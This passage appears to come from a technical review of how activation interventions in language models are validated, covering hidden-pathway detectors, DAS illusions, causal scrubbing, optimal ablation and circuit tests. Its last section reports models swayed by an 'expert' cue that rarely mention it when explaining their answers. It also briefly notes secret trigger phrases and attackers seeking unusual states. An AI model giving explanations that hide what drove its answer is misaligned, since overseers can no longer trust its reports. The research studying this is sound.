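Reversing the detector, so that *small* distances count as suspicious, doesn't fix it. For subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models, the two distances performed close to chance. When failed interventions are included, both distances tend to be larger for pathway-dominated interventions, with AUROCs from 0.53 to 0.84, probably because many failures are gentle changes that never open a pathway. A researcher who tested a distance measure on all interventions could conclude that it works, even though it fails on the successful ones, which are what people publish as evidence.

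Grant and colleagues proposed a more elaborate test, called Algorithm 1. It finds the natural activations of the intended class that are closest to the altered one, fits a flat surface through them, and projects the altered activation onto it. The part left over is the divergence vector. The algorithm adds this vector to a range of natural activations and classifies it as harmless if the output never changes by more than a set tolerance. Grant and colleagues warn that the test is only approximate, particularly when a divergence matters in some contexts and not in others.

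Their own toy network, described earlier, shows another problem. In case 1, the intervention worked only because a silent unit became active, while in case 2 it worked through an ordinary unit. The divergence vectors are (0, 0, 0, −0.5) for case 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0.5) for case 2. Adding the first to the network's four natural states changes none of their classes, so Algorithm 1 classifies case 1 as harmless. Adding the second changes one of the class B states to class A, so it classifies case 2 as harmful. A researcher looking for hidden pathways would want the opposite results. These results are based on the network's decisions; if we use the raw score with a small tolerance instead, both cases are harmful. (Neither paper makes this calculation.) The algorithm tests whether the unnatural part of an activation can affect the output, and an ordinary unit can respond to that part too.

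Liu and Chen reimplemented Algorithm 1 for their benchmark. Among successful interventions, its AUROC ranged from 0.23 to 0.87, with no consistent pattern across models and tasks.

### Clamping the later units

Their own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), examines the layers after the site. It needs no information about where a pathway might be.

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the activation of every later MLP neuron at the final token, separately for each answer. Quantiles of these values define the neuron's natural range for that answer.
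2. Run the intervention, and note the model's answer and the margin by which it wins.
3. Repeat the intervention, but clamp every later neuron to its natural range for that answer. A neuron above its range drops to the upper limit, one below rises to the lower limit, and the others are free to behave normally.
4. Measure how much of the margin has disappeared, in units of a typical natural margin:

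$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\text{margin after intervention} - \text{margin with later units clamped}}{\text{median margin on natural runs}} .$$

A score of 0 means unusual values contributed nothing to the decision, and 1 means they contributed an amount equal to the whole margin on a typical natural run.

The toy network shows how this differs from Algorithm 1. For class A, the silent unit's natural range is just zero. In case 1, the clamp sets it back to zero and the entire score of 0.5 disappears. The median natural score for class A is 0.375, so HPC is 0.5/0.375, or about 1.3. In case 2, every unit is already within its range, so nothing changes and HPC is 0. (This arithmetic is not in the paper either.)

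On the benchmark, this test worked well for all three unit-visible families. Among successful interventions, its average AUROC was between 0.82 and 1.00 in every model. It beat local PCA distance by at least 0.26 for every model, task and unit-visible family, and this held for each random seed in the three larger models.

Two simpler versions of the test show which steps matter. The first measures how far the later activations are from natural ones, without clamping them. Its AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.94, because some interventions produce unusual activity that has little to do with the answer. The second silences only the units that are never active on natural prompts. It failed on hijack and distributed pathways, with AUROCs mostly not far above chance, because those pathways use neurons that are normally active.

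The averages slightly overstate HPC's performance. When Liu and Chen pooled the successful GPT-2 interventions on the gender task, its AUROC for unit-visible pathways was only 0.68–0.77. Part of the drop may come from the pooling method, which ranks scores separately within each configuration. Those ranks aren't comparable if almost every success in one configuration used the wrong route and almost none in another did.

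A forceful intervention can also get a very high HPC even when natural activity would have been enough for the answer, because HPC measures lost margin, whether or not the answer changes. At strength 3, case 1 of the toy network has a score of 4.75. Clamping lowers it to 0.75, so HPC is 4/0.375, or nearly 11, but the score is still positive and the network still answers "A". Checking whether the answer stays the same under the clamp would separate such cases from those where the answer depends on unusual activity.

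### When every unit looks normal

Suppose two neurons always take the values (0, 1) or (1, 0) on natural prompts, whichever answer the model gives. Together they add $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ to the logit difference, so their contribution is always 0 on those prompts. An intervention that produces (1, 1) raises their contribution to 1, even though each neuron is within its natural range of 0 to 1. Clamping each neuron to that range changes neither value, so the contribution stays at 1.

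This is an in-range pathway, and range clamping fails on it almost everywhere. A possible remedy is to test the combination of activations by projecting the later ones onto the region that natural activations occupy. In the example, the natural states lie on the line $n_1 + n_2 = 1$. The nearest point to (1, 1) on that line is (0.5, 0.5), where the contribution is 0 again. Liu and Chen tried a version that projects onto nearby natural activations. The table shows AUROCs for in-range pathways among successful interventions, averaged over three seeds.

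| Model and task | Local PCA distance at the site | HPC with range clamping | HPC with local projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

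Projection helps in every row, but on Qwen's gender task it is still no better than guessing. That row uses 6 of 24 configurations because interventions there rarely succeeded. Results on GPT-2 also vary by task, with range clamping scoring 0.94 on agreement but only 0.54 on gender, where projection scored 0.57. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as the open problem.

### What a trained search finds

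Makelov and colleagues showed that distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a direction the model doesn't use. The planted pathways let researchers measure how often this happens when an easier route is available. On the gender task, Liu and Chen trained DAS in models that contained a unit-visible pathway. Between 81% and 100% of the successful interventions were pathway-dominated, depending on the model and family. In GPT-2, these directions changed the answer on 87–91% of examples. A researcher who looked only at that success rate would probably report that DAS had found the model's gender variable.

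On subject-verb agreement, the share varied much more. It was at most 7% in GPT-2, 17–26% in Pythia-1.4B, 46–47% in Pythia-6.9B and 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. The low figures for GPT-2 show that DAS doesn't always favor a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen attribute them to the strong natural signal, which leaves less room for the planted one to improve the search's result. The researchers chose the strength of the pathways, so these percentages don't estimate how often DAS goes wrong in practice.

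Training on a clean model doesn't fully prevent the problem. In one experiment, DAS was trained without a planted pathway, and the learned direction was then applied with one present, moving the activation further than an ordinary swap would. This overshoot was enough to activate the pathway, which dominated 56–77% of the successes on GPT-2's gender task.

In a harder version of the test, DAS could not use the direction it had found in the clean model or the 32 directions along which the site's activations vary most. This restriction excludes most of the genuine gender signal. DAS still changed the answer in 8–26% of cases with unit-visible pathways, and 76–100% of these successes were pathway-dominated.

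To steer the search away from such routes, Liu and Chen added a penalty to its training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} + 5\, d_{\text{later}} ,$$

where $d_{\text{later}}$ measures how far the later MLP activations are from those on natural runs with the intended answer. In a matched comparison on GPT-2's gender task, the penalty lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%. The pathway-dominated share of successes fell from at least 98.5% to under 5%. Before the penalty, then, no more than about 2% of all the interventions succeeded mainly through the model's own mechanism. With it, over 80% did. A usable natural route had been there all along, and the search had passed it over for an easier one.

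The penalty can't help a search find a natural route when none is available. When the search could not use the genuine directions, the penalty reduced its success rate, most sharply for hijack pathways (from 66% to 17%), but 92–100% of the remaining successes still came through the planted pathway. Liu and Chen advise against trusting restricted searches even with the penalty. They tested the penalty only on GPT-2, with the intervention at layer 2 and the pathway at layer 4. The test also favoured the penalty, because the penalty measures the activity that unit-visible pathways disturb.

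### How often does this happen in unmodified models?

Tests with planted pathways show what a detector can find, but not how common hidden pathways are. To estimate this, Liu and Chen ran HPC on the same four models without planted pathways, adding the store-sentence task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted the successful interventions with an HPC above 1, meaning that unusual activity supplies more than a typical natural margin.

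The share was at most 0.8% in every model and task for standard methods, which included patching the whole activation, adding the difference between two class averages, and ordinary DAS. This fits Wu and colleagues' view that the illusions seen in practice come from particular ways of training and evaluating DAS. It is also reassuring for researchers who use such methods on simple tasks, although none of these interventions used the large steering factors common in circuit tracing.

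Results from restricted searches were more mixed. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still changed the answer in 24–33% of cases after the researchers excluded its usual direction and the single direction of greatest variation. None of these 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. The genuine signal probably extends over more directions than the search excluded, so success in a restricted search does not by itself indicate a hidden pathway.

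Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. The table shows how many successes of the restricted search had an HPC above 1.

| Task | Excluding 1 direction of variation | Excluding 4 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 49 of 154 (32%) | 47 of 155 (30%) |
| Gender | 10 of 71 (14%) | 8 of 69 (12%) |
| Store sentences | 0 of 206 | 0 of 140 |

All the flagged interventions were at the final token in layer 20. Ordinary DAS at that site produced only 2 in 808 successes. The flagged interventions drove normally active neurons out of range, as hijack and distributed pathways do, and none relied on dormant units. Liu and Chen call the flagged interventions candidates because nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model.

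The 30% figure calls for caution. On this task, the search changed only 6% of answers on average over 12 configurations. In one configuration it changed 28%, which would be about 60 of the 154 successes. All the interventions in a configuration use the same trained direction, so the figure may depend on just a few directions. The flagged interventions also had larger margins than whole-activation patches at the same site, and a larger margin can shrink more when the neurons are clamped. Some of the answers might stay changed without the unusual activity.

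The opposite error is also possible, because later parts of the model may compensate for the clamp. The natural ranges come from the same templated prompts as the interventions, so a neuron that goes out of range on those prompts might reach the same value on other text.

The low rates for standard methods may only mean that the test is insensitive, so Liu and Chen applied the same threshold to models with planted pathways as a positive control. The threshold caught 80–94% of wrong-route successes when the pathway was unit-visible, but at most 2.6% when it was in-range. An observed rate of 0.8% therefore implies a true rate of around 1% if hidden pathways are unit-visible, but if they are all in-range, about 30% of successes could depend on them. These results are fairly strong evidence against hidden pathways that drive single units out of range, but almost no evidence about pathways that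 rely on unnatural combinations of in-range activations.

HPC misses even unit-visible pathways if they run through attention or through positions other than the final token, because it clamps only MLP neurons at that token. In the two largest models, the researchers checked only every second MLP layer after the site.

### How far to trust the benchmark

Liu and Chen acknowledge that three of their four pathway families are detectable by design with their proposed kind of test. These pathways drive neurons outside their range, which is what the detector checks for, so they treat the results as sanity checks. The in-range family is a more independent test, and the detector mostly fails on it.

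This is also a single preprint, posted on 30 September 2026. The first version covered only GPT-2 with one seed, and a revision four days later added the other three models. No independent group appears to have replicated it yet.

When the researchers reran one GPT-2 configuration with the same code and seed on a different GPU, the number of wrong-route successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853. HPC's AUROC among successes fell from 0.86 to 0.76, and Algorithm 1's fell from 0.72 to 0.51. Local PCA distance was below chance in both runs, so the main comparison held. But small differences between detectors in a single configuration are weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

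The closest independent evidence comes from Sutter and colleagues, who found parasite features in unmodified models and suspect that they are pervasive. Liu and Chen's rate was at most 0.8%, but the two studies looked for different things, which may explain the difference. Liu and Chen mostly trained DAS to control an answer through a property that really does determine it, so a natural route was available. In most of their tasks, Sutter and colleagues trained maps on rules that there was no reason to expect the models to follow, such as gender determining the number of a verb. Any such map that works has to connect things that the model keeps separate. Their carry-one variable for addition was a plausible hypothesis, but swapping it worked only with a more expressive map than ordinary DAS uses.

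HPC might also miss parasite features, since they can lead to states that the model reaches naturally on other inputs. If a sentence with a feminine subject puts the model in the state that normally produces a plural verb, the later neurons may all be in their natural range for "are". The clamp would then change nothing and HPC would be close to zero, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb. A researcher could detect the mistake only by examining the layers *before* the site to see what normally puts the model in that state.

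## How can interventions be kept close to natural activity?

Researchers can use a detector to look for unnatural activity after an intervention has run, but they can also try to prevent it by choosing what to write into the model. Methods for doing this differ in what counts as natural. Some allow any value that the component has produced before, some look for a value that later components can handle, and others require the whole activation to resemble real ones.

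### Values from matched inputs

The simplest method is to copy a value from a real input that differs from the base input in only one respect. For example, a model that reads dates might store the month in one part and the day in another. Copying the month from "14 February" into a run on "14 March" produces 14 February, which is an ordinary state. Copying it into a run on "31 March" produces 31 February, which is not a real date, although both values are natural on their own.

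Store sentences are easy to match because researchers can change the names and keep every other word. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, point out that this method needs pairs of prompts with nearly all the same tokens in the same positions, and that someone has to invent a suitable counterpart for each new task. For a broad behaviour there may be no obvious counterpart. They also note that a value from a matched prompt can carry information about the original. If two prompts differ only in their names, the parts outside a circuit can still supply everything else about the sentence, so the circuit gets credit for information it didn't supply.

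### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 Redwood Research post by Lawrence Chan and colleagues, gives a more systematic way to choose replacement values. The researcher first writes the explanation as a small graph, in which each node computes something understandable and corresponds to a part of the network. Two inputs are equivalent for a part if its node has the same value on both. The algorithm then swaps as many activations between equivalent inputs as the explanation allows, and measures how well the network still performs.

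In the post's example, a network reads three numbers and should return "true" if the first or the second exceeds 3. According to the hypothesis, part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the results, and part C is irrelevant. One scrubbed run on the input (5, 6, 7) might go like this (most of the numbers are made up here):

1. The hypothesis says that D represents "true" on this input. Pick a random input for which that also holds, say (8, 0, 4). On this one, A should represent "true" and B "false".
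2. For A, pick a random input whose first number exceeds 3, say (4, 9, 1). A supposedly ignores the other two numbers, so take them from another random input. A ends up running on (4, 7, 5).
3. For B, do the same with a second number of 3 or less. B might run on (9, 2, 3).
4. Run C on any random input.
5. Pass the three activations to D and record the output.

D now receives activations from three different inputs, none of them the original. The output should still be "true" if the hypothesis is right. In a deeper network the procedure repeats at every node back to the input. Averaging over many runs gives the scrubbed loss, which Redwood Research converts to a percentage:

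$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled labels}} - L_{\text{model}}} .$$

One test used a small transformer trained to classify whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first hypothesis was that three heads pass the important information to the output. Adding details about how two of them work gave a score of 88%, while adding details about only the third gave 84%. With both sets of details, the score was 72%, and a single run could combine activations from 51 inputs. Another test concerned induction heads, which continue repeated text by finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared. The usual account of these heads recovered only 35% of a two-layer model's performance. Redwood Research raised this to 86%, largely by letting information travel along more routes. The revised account is better, but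 some of the gain comes from claiming less, since allowing more routes rules out fewer outcomes.

Scrubbing uses only values that the parts have produced before, but it can combine them in unnatural ways. If a hypothesis treats month and day as independent, scrubbing will eventually produce 31 February. A fall in performance would show that the hypothesis omits a connection between the two, but not that either part has the wrong label.

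A false hypothesis can also pass because its errors cancel. Take a model that adds up several numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1 with equal probability, but whose answers are always 2 too high. The hypothesis says that the last number is irrelevant, so scrubbing replaces it at random:

| Last number | Share of runs | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchanged | 50% | 2 | 2 |
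| +1 becomes −1 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| −1 becomes +1 | 25% | 2 | 4 |

The average error is 2 both times, so the hypothesis gets a perfect score even though the model uses the last number. Comparing the errors run by run reveals the problem, because half of them changed by 2.

Redwood Research describes a less obvious case, in which a hypothesis can look more accurate because it misses a correlation between two noisy contributions. If each contribution has a variance of 1 and they are perfectly correlated, their sum has a variance of 4, but drawing them from separate inputs lowers it to 2. With less noise, the scrubbed model may do better than it should. The post suggests letting an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way affects the scrubbed behaviour most, which here would mean adding the correlation.

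Causal scrubbing needs other inputs on which a node has exactly the same value. It therefore can't swap two activations that represent almost equal temperatures, or test a claim about a combination of names that occurs only once in the dataset. The number of computations can also grow exponentially with the size of the explanation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output.

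Even a clean result is hard to interpret. One of the authors later said of scores such as 20% and 50%, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." He thought low scores had discouraged others from adopting the method because they make explanations look bad. He believed the explanations were in fact bad, and still considered the method the most reasonable measure available.

### The constant that does least damage

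Li and Janson distinguish two ways replacing a part's value can hurt performance. Deletion removes information the model needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so the model treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. For instance, a value copied from a sentence about Tom might make later heads attend to the name Tom when the input doesn't contain it. To measure how much a part matters, we want the effect of deletion alone.

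Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the part's value with the same constant on every input. It chooses the constant that keeps the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M(x \text{ with } A = a),\; M(x)\big).$$

Here $M$ is the model, $A$ is the part and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the difference between two predictions. Gradient descent starts from the part's average and adjusts the constant while the model's weights stay fixed. The average may not be good enough if, for example, a part outputs −1 or +1 equally often and later parts use only the square. The average is then 0, whose square is 0, but the square of the part's real output is always 1. Using either −1 or +1 as the constant would leave every model output unchanged, showing that the sign doesn't matter.

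Li and Janson compared replacement values for single heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small on the store sentences. For the median component, the last column gives the loss from optimal ablation as a share of the loss from each alternative.

| Replacement value | Rank correlation with matched prompts | Optimal ablation's relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Average | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Random other prompt | 0.828 | 17.7% |
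| Optimal constant | 0.907 | 100% |

The last column was almost certain to favour the best constant, because zero and the average are also constants and a randomly drawn value does no better on average. Still, the gaps are large. If the best constant tells the model nothing about the input, the extra loss from the other methods must come from spoofing, which would account for most of what they measure. The rank correlation is more independent evidence, because nobody trained the constants to agree with matched prompts.

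The same comparison for whole circuits is harder to interpret. With 1,000 edges intact and the rest replaced, the best circuits had 62% lower loss under optimal ablation than with averages, and 32% lower loss than with values from matched prompts. Li and Janson conclude that even matched prompts cause some spoofing. But the search trained the replacement constants together with the circuit, so the constants may also have corrected faults in the circuit, for example by shifting its average output.

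Comparisons with circuits that researchers had found by hand give further support. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the manual store-sentence circuit had a loss only 29% lower. Under the other methods, smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower than the manual one. This favours optimal ablation if the manual circuit is roughly right, but several results in earlier sections give reasons to doubt that.

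Optimal ablation also showed more clearly than added noise where information travels during factual recall. Li and Janson hid the subject of each prompt from GPT-2 XL, either by adding noise to its tokens or by replacing them with a trained constant (optimal ablation), and then restored the original output of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. With the constant, restoring layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered 1.7% on average. With noise, the best group recovered only 20.2%, and those middle groups recovered 7.0%.

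The best constant can still be a value the part never produces. If a part outputs 1 or 2 equally often and later parts simply copy it, the constant with the smallest squared error is 1.5. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing can remain, since every possible value may convey some information to the model. The method also assigns no importance to a part that only supplies a fixed offset, because the best constant is that offset.

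### Training the swap to land near natural states

Grant and colleagues keep DAS but change what it optimises. For every swap, they work out which values the algorithm's variables should have afterwards, collect natural activations that have those values, and average them. This average, $h_{CL}$, is the counterfactual latent vector. An additional loss pulls the patched activation $\hat h$ towards it:

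$$\mathcal{L}_{CL} = \tfrac12 \big\|\hat h - h_{CL}\big\|^2 - \tfrac12\, \frac{\hat h \cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h_{CL}\|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{CL} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{DAS}} .$$

The first term penalises distance from the target activation, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction as the target, so a perfect match scores −0.5. The weight $\epsilon$ sets how much this match matters relative to giving the predicted answer. If we change the month in 14 March to February, the target is the average activation on prompts about 14 February. There is no target for 31 February because there are no activations to average.

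They had a milder version of that difficulty in practice when they added the loss to DAS on a 7-billion-parameter model. The task involved continuous values, and few activations in the dataset had the right combination of values, so they had to generate a new prompt for every intervention. With a small $\epsilon$, the patched activations moved closer to natural ones and interchange accuracy didn't drop.

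A second version applies the loss only to the coordinates assigned to the variables, and can replace the usual DAS objective. Grant and colleagues tested it on artificial data with ten classes. Each class was a combination of one feature with two values and another with five, and the data also included 16 dimensions of noise. They trained a small network to predict the class and then fitted alignments to the network.

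| Training objective | Divergence (earth mover's distance) | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted answers only | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Counterfactual latent loss only | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The two alignments are almost equally accurate, although one diverges more than four times as far from natural activity. The researchers suspected that this divergence would affect accuracy on unfamiliar classes, so they trained alignments on four closely spaced classes and tested them on four widely spaced ones, and vice versa. Alignments trained with the new loss were more accurate on the unfamiliar classes, and over 30 training runs, divergence explained 73% of the variation in that accuracy.

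The effect is smaller than that percentage suggests. The fitted line falls by 0.34 for each unit of divergence, so lowering divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 would gain less than one percentage point (the paper does not include this calculation). The 30 runs used three training objectives, which could have affected divergence and transfer separately.

More fundamentally, an average of natural states may not behave like a natural state. The toy network with the silent unit, for example, doesn't assign the average of class A's natural states to class A. Pulling a patched state towards that average could stop a good intervention from working. Grant and colleagues present the loss as a first step. It penalises harmless and pernicious divergence alike, and they say that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

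### Projecting onto learned activations

Projection keeps the intervention unchanged but moves the resulting activation closer to natural ones before the model continues. The simple version moves it onto a flat surface through nearby natural activations, which works poorly where those activations lie along a curve. If they form a circle, for example, the point halfway between two opposite activations is the centre, which is a mixture of natural activations but far from all of them.

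In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) learn the shape from data instead. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from examples, on a language model's activations. Ordinary steering can corrupt activations and make the text less fluent. To repair steered activations, Luo and colleagues add noise and then use the diffusion model to remove it. Image editors already use this method on unrealistic pictures to bring back realistic detail while preserving most of the content.

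How much noise to add is a delicate choice. Suppose one coordinate naturally has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a bell-shaped distribution, and steering has pushed it to 5. We add noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and then replace the result with the best estimate of the natural value behind it. On average, this gives

$$\frac{5}{1+\sigma^2} .$$

A variance of 0.25 leaves the coordinate at 4, which is still very unusual. Raising the variance to 4 reduces the coordinate to 1, an ordinary value, but removes 80% of the intervention.

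A denoiser that handles the whole vector can also adjust the other coordinates to fit the steered one. If changing the month in a date produced 31 February, it might correct the date to 28 February. This is useful for steering, where only the resulting text matters. It is a problem when testing a claim about a circuit, because the researcher meant to change only the month but has also changed the day, and any effect on the output could come from either change.

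*UniSteer* (2026) uses flow matching for steering. Flow matching is a relative of diffusion in which a network learns to move points gradually from one distribution to another, and UniSteer guides this movement with text.

### What staying natural costs

All these methods estimate what is natural from a finite sample. A kind of state that occurs on one input in 1,000 has a 13.5% chance of being absent from a random sample of 2,000 inputs. If the behaviour being studied is rare, such as a response to a secret trigger phrase, the states that produce it may all look unnatural. A larger sample helps only if it includes inputs that produce those states.

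If two features always occur together, even unlimited data will contain no natural prompt with one but not the other. Researchers who want to change one feature alone therefore have no matched input to use and no set of activations to average. Projecting the altered activations back into the natural range would restore the correlation. Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't distinguish two such features, so a detector for one will pass as a detector for the other.

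A strict limit on distance from natural activity also rules out many harmless interventions. In an artificial network with known hidden pathways, Liu and Chen set several distance measures to catch 90% of the harmful interventions, and the measures also flagged 93–100% of those whose unnatural part had no effect on later layers. A strict limit would still miss some harmful interventions, because a state near natural activity can produce its answer through the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen put the diffusion method in the same category as these distance measures because it also uses only the activation at the intervention site.

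### When to leave the natural distribution on purpose

An unnatural intervention is the direct test of a claim about an unnatural state. If a company plans to steer a deployed model with a feature at six times its usual strength, it needs results at that strength rather than from the natural range. Similarly, zero ablation, which sets a part to zero, tests whether deleting the part would change the behaviour. Redwood Research rejects this method because interpretability researchers usually want to know whether the part carries relevant information, but it is the right test for an engineer who intends to delete the part.

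An attacker may search for inputs that drive a model into states that ordinary text never produces, and a circuit confirmed only on ordinary text is little evidence of how the model behaves in those states. Forcing activations to extreme values can reveal which pathways exist, but finding inputs that activate those pathways requires a separate search.

A strong intervention is also useful for testing a claim that something has no effect. Grant and colleagues note that a researcher may want to move an activation within its supposed null-space to check that the output stays the same. In a linear step, a direction that should contribute nothing but actually contributes 0.01 is easy to miss, and multiplying it by 100 makes the error obvious. Redwood Research makes the related point that if a part's output were unused, we could in principle replace it with huge numbers without affecting the model's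 behaviour. In real models this would wreck the behaviour, so hardly any part is unused in that strict sense.

Correlated features are the hardest case because the claim is about normal operation but can only be tested in an unnatural state. A researcher can change one feature while holding the other fixed, using the smallest change that separates them. If the output follows the changed feature, that is some evidence that later layers use it. This evidence is weaker than a natural experiment would give, because the response may come from a pathway that is active only when the two features disagree.

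## What should a rigorous validation check?

Keeping an intervention close to natural activity removes one source of false results, but researchers also need a comparison to know what to expect if the explanation is wrong. They can compare a circuit with random circuits, try the search method on a model whose circuit they already know, or repeat an intervention with a direction unrelated to the variable being studied.

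### Comparing a circuit with chance

In a hypothesis test, researchers start from a default assumption, the null hypothesis, and reject it only if the data would be very unlikely under it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses such tests to check whether a circuit performs like the full model, contains everything the task depends on, and has no unnecessary edges.

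To compare performance, let $s_C$ and $s_M$ be the scores of the circuit and the model on the same prompt. The null hypothesis is that each is about equally likely to do better:

$$\Big|P(s_C > s_M) - \tfrac12\Big| \le 0.1 .$$

A circuit fails the test only if it scores higher than the model on clearly more than 60% or clearly fewer than 40% of prompts. The test doesn't account for the size of the differences, so a circuit that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest would pass.

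To look for missing parts, the researchers remove the circuit and check whether the remaining network's score depends on the full model's score. If it does, the rest of the network has information about the task. To look for unnecessary edges, they add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of deleting one added edge. The added edges are presumably useless, so an original edge counts as unnecessary if the effect of deleting it is clearly no greater than the 90th percentile of the effects of deleting added edges.

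Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six published circuits. Two came from models made with Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights, so the correct circuit follows from the program. Both behaved as ideal circuits should, but the other four, which came from trained models, all failed the performance test. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed the other two tests, and the Docstring circuit passed only the one for unnecessary edges. The store-sentence and Greater-Than circuits failed all three. Deleting about 20% of the store-sentence edges, or half of the Greater-Than edges, barely changed faithfulness.

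Both circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. Comparing circuits by removing them was less useful, because removing either one did more damage than removing the whole model when the replacement values came from matched prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found much the same for heads. A large effect from removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is a good one.

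Passing the tests for performance and missing parts means only that the researchers could not reject the null hypothesis, which is more likely with little data. Suppose a circuit beats the model on 75% of prompts. With 100 prompts, this is strong evidence of a difference, and the circuit fails. With 20 prompts, a circuit whose true rate is the permitted 60% would do at least this well about 13% of the time, which is too often to reject the null hypothesis, so the circuit passes. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests pass a bad circuit. All three tests use only the task score, so a circuit with the right edges and the wrong labels would pass them.

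*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) trains an agent to find circuits in GPT-2 small by removing edges. It then tests whether each circuit contains the components that earlier researchers identified, whether ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, and whether a random subgraph of the same size fails to reproduce it. On seven behaviours that the agent had not seen in training, faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04 after ablation, and the random subgraphs scored 0.00. The circuits contained 42 of the 44 components that earlier work had named for six of these behaviours.

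The random subgraph is a weak baseline because it rarely keeps a whole path intact. If it keeps 500 of 3,000 candidate edges, it has a one in six chance of keeping any particular edge, but only about a 1 in 216 chance of keeping a particular path of three edges. These checks also don't catch a circuit with too many edges. The agent's 628-edge circuit for choosing the pronoun after "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" passed every check, with a faithfulness of 0.997, while ACDC reached 0.94 with 67 edges. The test that Shi and colleagues use for unnecessary edges might have found some of the extra ones.

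### Testing the search on a known circuit

Mueller and colleagues designed MIB to compare search methods rather than individual circuits. Researchers submit their results for scoring on a private test set, whose store sentences contain names and objects missing from the public data. MIB also includes a model that its creators trained to use a known circuit for store sentences, following the approach of InterpBench. On that model, AUROC measures how well a method ranks the true edges above the others. On ordinary models, the main measure is the average distance from perfect faithfulness across circuits of many sizes.

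| Search method | Distance from perfect faithfulness, GPT-2 small (0 is best) | AUROC on the known circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| EAP-IG, varying the inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, varying the activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

These are baselines from April 2025, and newer submissions may score higher. Patching every edge gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but ranked edges worse than chance in the model with the known circuit. The columns describe different models, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that the method did poorly because it is so slow that it was run on fewer examples. Even so, a method that finds faithful circuits in one model may not find the correct edges in another.

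A second part of MIB tests claims about variables, using prompts for which competing hypotheses predict different answers. Suppose a multiple-choice question has options A to D, and the correct answer is D. In the source question, the options are labelled W, X, Y and Z, and the correct answer is the second, X. If researchers replace the variable that stores the answer's position with its value from the source question, the model should output "B". If they replace the variable that stores the answer letter instead, it should output "X".

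For the letter variable in Gemma-2-2B, DAS averaged 95% across layers and replacing the whole activation averaged 62%, but both reached 100% in their best layer. Replacing the whole activation at the last token after the last layer must produce the source's answer, because the prediction depends only on that activation. Reporting only the best layer would have made this inevitable result look as good as the DAS result.

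MIB's main weakness is that it scores only outputs and accepts almost any invertible map, even a non-linear one. The best baseline scored 66% on the carry-one variable in Llama-3.1-8B. Sutter and colleagues did better with a more expressive map, but the same kind of map could also find a "carry-three" variable. A private test set doesn't prevent this, because parasite features can work on new inputs.

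Testing a method on models with known circuits shows whether it works on that kind of model, but compiled models often lack the interactions between parts that cause problems for it in trained models.

### Taking the variable out of the control

*What Would Falsify It?* sets a standard for claims that a model uses particular information. In the study, models answer multiple-choice questions after reading that "a domain expert" chose a certain wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the share of answers naming that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, the models rarely mentioned the expert. The study tests whether the cue still affects the computation that produces the explanation.

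In one experiment, researchers copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This changed the output by 0.194 when the activations came from a prompt with the original cue, and by 0.189 when the prompt had a different cue. Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations of this kind, regardless of which option the cue named.

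Another experiment fitted directions that encode the option named by the cue and removed them from the activation. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fit was excellent ($R^2$ of 0.955), but removing the direction shifted the output only 0.28% as much as changing the cue did. This effect was still consistently larger than that of random directions matched to the usual variation of the activations. The researchers then repeated the fit with scrambled cue labels. The resulting directions contained no information about the cue, yet they produced 61–76% of the original effect. The study had required this share to be reliably below 50%, so the claim failed. It would have appeared to pass if the researchers had used only random directions as a control.

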